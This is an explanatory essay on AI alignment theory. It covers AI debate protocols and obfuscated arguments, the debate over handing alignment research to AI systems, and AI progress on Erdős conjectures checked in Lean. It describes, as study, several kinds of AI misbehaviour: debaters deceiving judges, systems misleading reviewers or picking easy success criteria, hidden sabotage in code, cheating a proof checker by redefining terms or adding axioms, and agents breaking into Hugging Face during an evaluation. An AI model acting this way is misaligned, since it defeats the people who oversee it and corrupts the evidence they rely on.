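Irving and colleagues proved a general version. For any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, there is a fast judge such that the best play leads to the right answer. A fast judge who only checks a single system's answer can handle the problems in NP, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

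The proof takes a few lines because it relies on a textbook theorem, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes that the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes and that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know how many primes are in each half of the range. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and listed reasons to worry, including that people might believe what they want to hear and that nearly perfect play might not be honest. They ran one small experiment, in which debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% for a program that was shown only six pixels of a handwritten digit.

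### The cost of being honest

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. The dishonest side found many tactics, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had made the statement but had not seen what came after it.

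They could not stop one tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false, with a few errors that neither can locate. To build one, the dishonest debater asserts a series of subclaims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, ten of them have about a one in a thousand chance of all being true, so the argument almost certainly contains a falsehood. The honest debater can only reply that any given step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater would say the same about a long, correct argument.

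Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody knows. A quick test proves that the factors exist. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, because factoring is obviously harder than the quick test. They could not find such a clear difference in the physics arguments.

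The 2018 theorem was still correct, since a debater with unlimited computing power can factor RSA-2048. But the criterion was only that the honest side could win, no matter how much computation it needed. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters' computation is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play might take too much computation to find. The new finding was that people could exploit this limit often, in ordinary language, and in ways that looked like honest debate.

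### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) made resource limits part of the definition of a debate protocol. The definition limits the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time, and the number of times the judge consults a person. Within these limits, the honest debater must win more than half the time against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power.

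Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, which answers yes-or-no questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. This is closer to real oversight than a judge with a known algorithm, but some famous theorems about checking the work of one powerful machine are false when the work involves an oracle. The researchers got around this by making two machines compete.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out her whole reasoning, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the reasoning has T steps, the debaters need time proportional to about T log T, but the number of questions people must answer does not depend on T.

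People don't always agree, so the main theorem lets the oracle's answers be random. Suppose Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out because of a clear flaw in its method, and estimates that three-quarters of people would see the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge only that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. This version also assumes that if the oracle's probabilities change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times δ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

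The theorem avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write everything out, but this requirement also limits the theorem's use. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to produce. The theorem also doesn't cover questions that people consistently get wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rewrote the proof of the main theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They did this mostly to learn Lean, but advised readers to trust the constants in the formal version over those in the paper. Such a check confirms that a protocol satisfies a definition, but it could not have shown in 2018 that the definition ignored how much computation an honest debater needs.

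### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to breaking claims into smaller ones, so that Alice no longer has to write out the full argument. They also gave Bob an easier job. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, divides the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
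3. Alice picks a subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if she got the direction wrong.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly. Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob no longer has to find the false one, because he can give each subclaim a probability of 99%. Alice will probably pick a true one. Bob's estimate for it will be off by only one percentage point, so she will gain almost nothing.

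An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority, the argument has ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10, because ten 1% chances of error can add up to 10%. If Bob rejects a true conclusion that has a stable argument, he must be clearly wrong about some subclaim, and Alice can pursue that error until a person sees it. If the argument is unstable, Bob can reject the conclusion by doubting every step slightly.

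For a debate with d rounds, the main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is how often her answers are right and η is a small error.

Alice therefore earns less if she lies often. A second theorem applies when training reaches a stable state in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. If nearly all the questions have stable arguments that Alice can give, she answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of them correctly.

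Developers would need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him requires the right answers, which would take exponential time to compute.

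Soundness doesn't require stability, so a fragile argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. This no longer holds if developers make an argument stable by having Alice support each claim with several pieces of evidence and take the majority. The pieces must then be independent, and the protocol can't check that they are. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* tries to formalise this problem. Its writer doesn't work on debate and published the attempt partly because no expert had checked it.

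### Whether the repair solved the original problem

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the new protocol in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it solved her examples from 2020. She had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The new protocol gives a dishonest Alice no advantage, but an honest Alice may also be unable to win with it if her argument is long and fragile. Barnes noted that the stability requirement rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. The theorem therefore covers only part of the problem that prompted it. The paper now describes the protocol as mitigating obfuscation, and suggests that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for the rest.

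In the same discussion, Irving also acknowledged that Alice and Bob need similar knowledge and abilities. Otherwise, a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't answer.

According to a footnote in the July 2026 version of the paper, the original main theorem also had an error, caused by the definition of stability, and three later co-authors found and fixed it. The acknowledgements credit the proof assistant Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof. Other people could find the error because the theorem was stated precisely, but it had been public for some time by then.

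In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and used tasks with verifiable answers. They present the work as a study of misaligned incentives. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by another group of theorists, removes one of the debaters. It extends efficient single-prover protocols to computations that consult an oracle, the setting in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had relied on competition between debaters in 2023.

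### Problems written for other fields

Several of these open questions now appear in public lists from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI expects that researchers can turn many gaps in alignment into well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. It wants to fund people in those fields who don't yet work on alignment. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes as a £15 million global fund. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

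Each entry in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, one of the lists, has a summary of the problem, an explanation of why it matters and suggestions for further reading. Most also have subproblems. In the entry on debate, AISI introduces the game in two sentences, names four versions of the protocol, and says that all of them are insufficient in some way. The entry's ten subproblems vary a great deal in precision. In one, AISI asks whether anyone can remove a factor from the bound on Bob's computation or prove that the bound can't be improved. In another, AISI suspects that the exponential-time step in the proof is necessary, and asks readers to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample", either of which would be an answer. But in the same subproblem AISI also asks whether its notion of stability is the right one, and gives no test for a better definition. That was a good question,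 since the error in the theorem came from that definition.

In its entry on heuristic arguments, AISI asks for a way to make informal arguments about mathematical systems machine-checkable. The first subproblem is to prove ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture. This looks like the most precise problem on the list, but AISI's one-sentence statement doesn't mention that ARC doubts a proof is possible, or that ARC would also learn a lot from a refutation. The second subproblem is to find methods of estimating the probabilities of rare events. AISI would welcome even an algorithm far too slow to use, but it doesn't specify a required accuracy or a baseline to beat.

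Other entries show the same range:

| Entry | What AISI asks for | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | A natural class of functions that people can defend efficiently but not learn efficiently | An example with proofs, though someone must judge whether it is natural |
| Correctness and honesty | A definition of honesty that lets debate work under weaker assumptions | A theorem, though someone must judge whether the definition captures honesty |
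| Independence of evidence | A way to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent | Not stated |
| Moonshots | Other ways to build and deploy AI that credibly reduce the risk | Not stated, and no subproblems |

UK AISI cautions that the level of detail reflects what its teams and collaborators have worked on, not what matters most. Debate has the most precise subproblems largely because it already had theorems. In its separate list on learning theory, AISI asks how to limit what a system can do in the small share of cases that the debate theorems don't cover. This question is pressing if one error could cause great harm, but AISI doesn't say what kind of limit would be enough.

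The lists also depend on other documents and on people. A reader has to study the 2025 paper to understand most of the debate subproblems. UK AISI wrote its guidance for researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Shortlisted applicants in the first round spent four weeks developing their proposals with a research sponsor. When a member of the Lean community asked why complexity theory was on the agenda, Irving replied with a link to the list (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2025).

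AISI's complexity theory list doesn't name AI systems among its intended solvers. An AI system could still attempt the subproblems that ask for a proof or a counterexample, and a program could check any proof it wrote in Lean. AISI would have to decide what counts as an answer to the other subproblems.

### Whether an early criterion saved time

Christiano took about eighteen months to formulate the ELK problem statement, and ARC then needed more than three years to reach conjectures it could test numerically. Debate had a formal criterion in its first paper but developed no faster. It took two years for experiments to show that the criterion left out something essential, three more for a theorem that accounted for the computation an honest debater needs, and another two for a theorem that didn't require the full argument.

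Debate's revisions built on one another more than ARC's did. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors kept the two competing systems and the limited judge, but changed what the debaters could compute and which arguments they could use. They could see which assumption of the 2018 theorem had failed, and most of the theory around it remained useful. ARC more often had to change what it was trying to define, from an honest reporter to an explanation to an estimator. But the guarantees for debate also became narrower. The 2018 theorem covered everything in PSPACE, while the later ones cover arguments that Alice can write out in full or arguments that are stable.

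The early criterion may not deserve the credit for this, because debate resembles interactive proofs, which complexity theorists had studied for decades. Irving and colleagues could take their definitions and main theorem almost ready-made from that work, while researchers on heuristic arguments had no such theory to borrow. The two histories also aren't independent, since Christiano helped to write the 2018 debate paper, the 2020 update and the ELK report. The ultimate goal stated in the 2020 update was already to learn anything that a machine learning model knows.

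The formal criterion also did little to speed up the discovery of its main flaw. Irving and colleagues stated in 2018 that they allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, and they recommended debates between people as a way to learn more. The experiments that exposed the flaw used human debaters, human judges and physics questions, so researchers did not have to wait for better AI systems before running them.

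## 2022 to 2026: the argument over leaving theory to AI systems

In August 2022, while ARC was trying to define a heuristic argument, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to alignment research* that it wanted AI systems to take over most alignment work. OpenAI wrote that nobody knew of a solution that would keep working for arbitrarily capable systems, and that finding one was probably very difficult. It aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and to let that system look for better methods.

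OpenAI's plan relies on the belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with help from AI systems. Researchers would spend less time producing research and more time reviewing what AI systems produced. OpenAI had some evidence that AI systems could help with the reviewing. When a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, people found 50% more flaws in the summaries on average. OpenAI also listed ways the plan could fail. An assistant's biases could spread into the reviews, and even the weakest model able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use.

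In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI gave a new team four years and 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a huge scale. One success criterion, given in a footnote, is that a solution must come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. People judge whether a solution meets this criterion, so its reliability depends on how well they can distinguish sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

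### Whether judging is easier than producing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who co-led the new team, defended OpenAI's belief more fully. He observed that in many areas people can recognise good work that they couldn't do themselves. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly even when nobody knows a fast way to find one.

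Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right.

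Leike gave some exceptions himself. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Judging work is also harder when whoever did it wants to fool the judge, or when the judge can't test it. A reviewer who suspects that a program contains hidden sabotage can't safely run it, and might find it easier to rewrite it from scratch.

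He also argued, without depending on examples, that if people couldn't judge alignment research, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and research by people would be hopeless too.

Critics doubted that reviewers could judge alignment research well enough. In a discussion of Leike's proposal in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one reader objected that rewarding an AI system for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argued that judging alignment research might well be easier than producing it, but is still difficult at present.

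### Clients who don't know what to ask for

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the main obstacle to outsourcing alignment research to AI systems was the people who would assign it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compared them to the client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, and a more skilful expert wouldn't help because the order itself is the problem.

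In Wentworth's AI example, a developer asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan the model has just proposed. The model predicts the text that would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal activity and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager concludes that the answer is trustworthy. Nobody notices that the answer was not a prediction about the plan. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler than this.

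Clients like these can't solve the problem by finding a better expert, because it takes some expertise to recognise one. Similarly, a person who can't tell expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense can't train an AI model to produce expert writing. They also can't learn by trial and error, since they don't know when they have failed. Wentworth considered better user interfaces, which have prevented many mistakes in other fields. After pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake, designers put a small rubber wheel on its lever so that it felt different from the one beside it. But those designers already knew which mistake to prevent, so someone still has to understand alignment.

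He therefore said that people who hope to hand alignment to AI systems should learn more about it themselves, particularly about aligning systems much smarter than people. He didn't think they had to become complete experts, because he expected each improvement in their understanding to make them somewhat better clients.

Some readers objected that this argument would also rule out ordinary delegation. People routinely hand over intellectual work that they couldn't do themselves, and most office jobs depend on it. One commenter argued that if ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge were still running, people could enter proposals written by ChatGPT, which would receive the same scrutiny as those written by people. But this would work only because ARC had already written the problem statement and had researchers who could find the flaws in a proposal.

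A later review of Wentworth's post took a middle position. The reviewer agreed with Leike that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent one, and thought that cautious people could get useful work from an AI expert by checking its proposals slowly. Developers might also train the AI to explain itself in whatever way helps its audience most. But they could test those explanations only on subjects they understood, and would have to hope that the explanations were as good for alignment. The reviewer also worried that a reckless company would get reckless plans from its AI and follow them.

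### Carlsmith on judging the work and judging the worker

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined why some research is harder to judge than other research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he set the goal of building an AI system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argued that such a system is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who thinks people could align a superintelligence unaided should therefore expect them to be able to build this system too.

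A student who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could check its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or find out who wrote and reviewed it, which he calls process-focused evaluation. Most judgements combine the two. For example, a detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. A superintelligent suspect could do so easily, so the alibi's detail and consistency would not show that it was true.

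This distinction weakens Leike's argument that people must be able to judge alignment research if they can do it at all. People usually have good reason to think that a colleague was trying to get the work right, but they may have no such reason with an AI system. In that case, they could recognise a correct solution from a person and still accept a wrong one from an AI system.

AI systems can help people judge outputs, for example by breaking a question into parts or debating the answer. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. He doesn't expect a large team of casual online workers to judge new research in string theory, however well the AI systems argue. People can also study how an AI system's behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. If they can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and see how it does on level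 2. The result is evidence about level 3, unless the system is deliberately misleading them.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they look at whether a score has improved.
- In "normal science", they run experiments and check mathematics. People still have to decide what the results mean, but they have a good record of reaching agreement in fields such as physics and biology.
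- In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements often last for centuries.

The classification depends on how people can test an idea, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could check, so Carlsmith counts it as normal science. He classes the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge and the 2018 paper on debate as conceptual because nobody could test them properly when they appeared.

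Carlsmith also puts ARC's 2024 paper on backdoors in the conceptual group, although it contains theorems. He explained why such work belongs there in a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. The main contribution of this kind of research is usually a formal definition that captures something important. A proof checker can confirm what follows from the definition, but people have to decide whether it captures the right thing.

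A good problem statement can therefore turn conceptual research into normal science. ARC arrived at the no-coincidence conjecture after years of argument, and people still have to argue about whether it captures what ARC wanted. But trying to prove or refute the conjecture is mathematics, which other people know how to check.

### Starting with experiments

Carlsmith's strategy doesn't depend on people writing such statements in advance. He would automate experimental alignment research before conceptual research, because people can judge experimental work better, and then use the automated research to improve their methods of judging. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also ask an AI system to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Carlsmith is cautiously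 optimistic that people can build an automated alignment researcher without major advances that only argument can test, but he assumes that getting from there to a safe superintelligence will require some.

One commenter replied that normal science already depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. A researcher who trusted only experiments would repeat both and get the same two numbers. The commenter's explanation was that one of the experiments had not measured reabsorption at all. Carlsmith answered that people could test this explanation once an AI system suggested it. The commenter was not satisfied, because people can usually check an AI system's report that a paper is missing an important idea, but not a report that nothing is missing.

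A single example is enough to show that a success criterion is unfaithful, as the human simulator does for a reporter's loss on labelled questions. If an AI system looks for such an example and finds none, that is much weaker evidence that the criterion is faithful.

### Capabilities research is easier to measure

Companies have commercial reasons to develop better ways to judge AI systems' work, because many fields need them. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, since alignment researchers could use the same methods. But he and others think AI systems may speed up capabilities research (work on making AI systems more powerful) before they can do much for alignment theory.

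A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave a general reason for this. People can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue, or later by chip and electricity production, but they have no comparable measure of alignment and have to rely on judgement, which may be wrong. If a training run goes badly, developers lose some time and money and can try again, whereas a mistake about whether a powerful system is safe might not leave them another chance. The commenter concluded that capabilities research could be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment research would remove the difference. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

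*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the same difference as one between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria on which experts agree. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until new experiments and a new theory changed their minds.

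One such task is combining pieces of evidence that share a weakness. Suppose developers run five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If all five would fail only because of the same mistaken assumption, the chance is one in ten. AI systems could make shared weaknesses harder to notice, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and can produce far more studies than people can read. They also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. A person writing a test for deceptive behaviour probably wouldn't let the model under test see a file named "scheming_test.py", but an AI agent might.

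These arguments make a machine-checkable criterion look valuable, because it gives AI systems something to work towards in alignment too. But the institute's researchers also list "measuring what you care about" among the tasks that people judge badly. A success criterion is such a measure, and people can fail to notice that it is wrong, whether they or an AI system wrote it.

### Christiano's case for theory now

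When Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026, he argued for doing theoretical work now. He thought most alignment work should go into understanding how current systems behave, but that a few people should look for fundamentally new methods in case the existing ones fail. ARC was also hiring someone to lead its work on automation, so he wasn't arguing against using AI systems for research.

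His argument is about what the world would be like after existing methods had failed. He expects that developers might gain months or years by slowing down, but thinks even a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve. AI systems would speed up many kinds of work but could not completely replace people. Their conceptual research might still be "slop", meaning work that looks good in the short term but has little value. Human attention would be scarce because much of it would go to immediate dangers. In those conditions, he expects people to struggle to start any ambitious project that they haven't already "systematized".

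He also doubts that better AI systems would remove these limits. Many systems can work at once, but some research has to happen in sequence, and there might be little time for it. If the systems found a solution in an unfamiliar area, people might not understand it quickly enough to trust it.

Some researchers hope that watching methods fail will show how to replace them. Christiano wouldn't rely on this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, he saw no need for a new idea to explain how a more capable system might try to take over a government in pursuit of its reward. He thinks the failure is already visible on a smaller scale, so people can start thinking about it now.

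### What his numbers mean

Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that people could no longer get competitive work out of AI systems without the systems taking over. His estimate of the chance of a takeover is similar, but he calls this partly a coincidence. AI systems could take over if developers used existing methods badly, even if those methods were good enough in principle. And if the methods did break down, people might find a replacement in time.

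He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. This is the bottom of the 10–20% range that Matolcsi remembered from his time there. Christiano thinks people can explain essentially everything that happens inside a computer program, but that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network to behave that way.

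Overall, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This is 2% of the risk, or 0.4 percentage points. If success removed all the risk and couldn't happen without that work, a 10% chance of success would reduce the risk from 20% to 18%. His estimate is a fifth of this because neither condition holds. Ignoring smaller benefits, which he also counts, the calculation has the form

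relative reduction = 0.10 × r × w ≈ 0.02,

where r is the share of the risk that success would remove and w is the share of ARC's chance of success that depends on doing the work now. The product of r and w then has to be about 0.2. For instance, success might remove half the risk, and 40% of the chance of success might depend on starting now. Christiano doesn't give values for r or w. The 20–30% chance of a breakdown affects r, because success would matter most if existing methods had failed.

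These are one person's guesses about events with no precedent, and he published them while recruiting for ARC. If the chance of success were 2% instead of 10%, the risk would fall from 20% to about 19.9% by the same calculation. One commenter was more pessimistic than he was about the alignment techniques in current use, and thought none had a real chance of working for much more capable systems. If so, a breakdown is much more likely than 20–30%, and an alternative would be worth more.

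Christiano expects to learn fairly soon if he is wrong, because ARC is now pursuing a specific technical claim that could turn out to be false. He sees a significant chance that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months. ARC could not have said this in 2022, when it had no agreed way to tell whether an estimator was good enough.

### The case for waiting

AI systems may soon write problem statements faster and better than people do now. In 2025 Carlsmith found the best systems decent at philosophy and better at it than most smart undergraduates. He noted that conceptual research might be easier to automate than experimental research in one respect, because AI systems don't have to wait for experiments to finish. Leike thought that automated researchers might help people work out which long-term theoretical questions to study. If they can, people could wait and choose from a much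 better list of questions.

Christiano replied that AI systems' conceptual work might still be poor when people need it most. Leike thought that choosing the right problems could make alignment research far more effective, but it was also the part of his job he would least like to entrust to a model whose alignment was in doubt. A system that chooses the problems can mislead people without making a false claim, by directing them away from the work that matters. This is a good reason to check an AI system's choice of problems, but it doesn't show that people would choose better ones.

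Early statements may also be wrong, or out of date by the time a capable AI system reads them. ARC replaced several versions of its problem within months in 2021, and the 2018 criterion for debate left out how much computation the honest debater needs. Christiano replies that his 2016 post on what powerful AI might look like describes AI in 2026 well. He expects the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be smaller. But predicting what AI systems will look like is different from stating the right problem about them. Christiano now thinks the post put too much emphasis on new methods and too little on scientific understanding.

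A better reply is that people learned from the problem statements they replaced. Researchers had a debate protocol to test, and by testing it they found that debate had to account for the honest side's computation. If nobody had written that protocol down, an AI system starting work later might have had to make the same mistake first. But it could perhaps have done so in an afternoon, in which case the years people spent on the problem would have saved very little time.

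The theory may also prove unnecessary. Christiano's estimates imply a 70–80% chance that existing methods don't break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Leike doubted in particular that eliciting latent knowledge would be one of the main obstacles. OpenAI had found a surprisingly small gap between how well a model could recognise flaws in its answers and how well it pointed them out when asked, but Leike found it worrying that the gap didn't shrink in larger models. Like other experiments on the problem, this one covers only answers that people can check, so it is poor evidence about the case that worried ARC.

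Christiano answers the general point by comparing theory to insurance, which can be worth buying even if people probably won't need it. Whether theory is worth the effort depends on what else the same people could do. He acknowledges that these alternatives are one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work but that AI systems take over anyway because developers apply the methods badly. In that situation, a talented researcher would do more good by improving the monitoring of AI systems than by stating a conjecture.

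Christiano, however, thinks that few projects of similar size would reduce risk as much, though he gives no estimates for the alternatives. Research on a problem also takes fewer people away from other work on securing AI systems if the researchers come from other fields. For example, most of the academics the UK AI Security Institute hopes to reach with its lists would not otherwise have been securing AI systems. But writing the lists still took the time of people who understand alignment, and there are few of them.

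### What people would have to do themselves

The two sides often argue about different claims. One is that people must write the problem statement, another is that they must write the success criterion, and a third is that they only need to understand the field well enough to judge a solution. For example, an AI system could propose fifty problem statements for people to choose from. Those people would need to understand alignment, but they wouldn't have to write anything. And a manager could tell an AI system to raise a benchmark score without knowing what the benchmark measures.

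Wentworth's argument is mainly about understanding. A client who knows which questions make sense can reject a bad answer, even if an expert wrote the question. OpenAI's plan also needs people who understand the field to do the reviewing. The case for waiting hardly affects this claim, because people who wait for AI systems to frame the problems will still have to decide whether to believe the results, and may need years to learn how. As one participant in the debate over Wentworth's post put it, people's expertise is not static, so they might later be able to judge a solution that nobody can judge today. People can acquire this expertise by writing problem statements, but also by running experiments or trying to solve problems that others have stated.

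The comparison with capabilities research and Carlsmith's three kinds of research support having a clear criterion, whoever writes it. People also have a reason to control the criterion themselves, because an AI system that wrote one for its own work could choose one that is easy to meet. It could do this even without bad intentions, if its training had rewarded whatever people approve of. A separate AI system could write the criterion instead, but people would have to trust that system. They therefore need at least to examine the criterion and look for flaws in it, which takes less time than writing one but just as much understanding.

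Christiano gives the most direct argument that people should write the problem statements too. He expects it to be hard to start an unsystematised project in a crisis. His argument is strong if AI systems can research a stated problem well before they can state good problems themselves, and if the crisis comes in between. It is weaker if AI systems gain both abilities at about the same time, because people who understand the field could then ask them for a problem statement when they need one.

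## 2025 to 2026: how AI systems fared on precise and open-ended problems

Much of the argument over leaving alignment theory to AI systems depends on whether they can solve well-stated problems before they can state good problems themselves. This is easiest to check in mathematics, which has many open problems with exact statements and programs that can verify proofs. In 2026 AI systems solved some of these problems, including a few that mathematicians had worked on for decades. There is less evidence from alignment research, and most of it comes from scored tasks.

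### Sixty-eight conjectures and a fixed budget

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open. AI systems had already solved some, but many of those were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Bloom therefore picked the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom turned his selection into a benchmark of 68 conjectures for Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

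One of the conjectures dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, the number of possible selections. The fraction is 8/16, or 0.5, for the first set, and mathematicians had found sets that lower it to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

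This disproof cost $405, which was too much to count towards the official score. Epoch AI reports the official run separately from its later, less systematic attempts:

| Who tried | Spending | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | Up to $300 per attempt | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, official run | Up to $300 per attempt | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | Over $220,000 in total | 5 |
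| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | Not known | 17 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, and includes many solutions that OpenAI released in October.

All five models had the same precise statements, and four of them solved nothing, so a precise statement was not enough on its own. But once a more capable system existed, people could give it the old statements unchanged, including one that Erdős had posed 95 years earlier. This is some support for writing problem statements in advance. The comparison with alignment is imperfect because alignment researchers still disagree about what an explanation is, whereas the meaning of "whole number" has not changed since 1931.

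The official scores may also understate how much mathematics the models could do, because writing a proof in Lean is a large job in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. An OpenAI model's solution took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite but that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

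### What a proof checker certifies

Lean's kernel, its core program, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. An AI system could still cheat by proving a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or adding an axiom that assumes the result.

The benchmark therefore uses a checker called Comparator, which starts from a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator accepts a proof only if it meets three conditions:

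1. The statement, and every definition it depends on, is identical to the trusted copy.
2. The proof uses no axioms except Lean's three standard ones.
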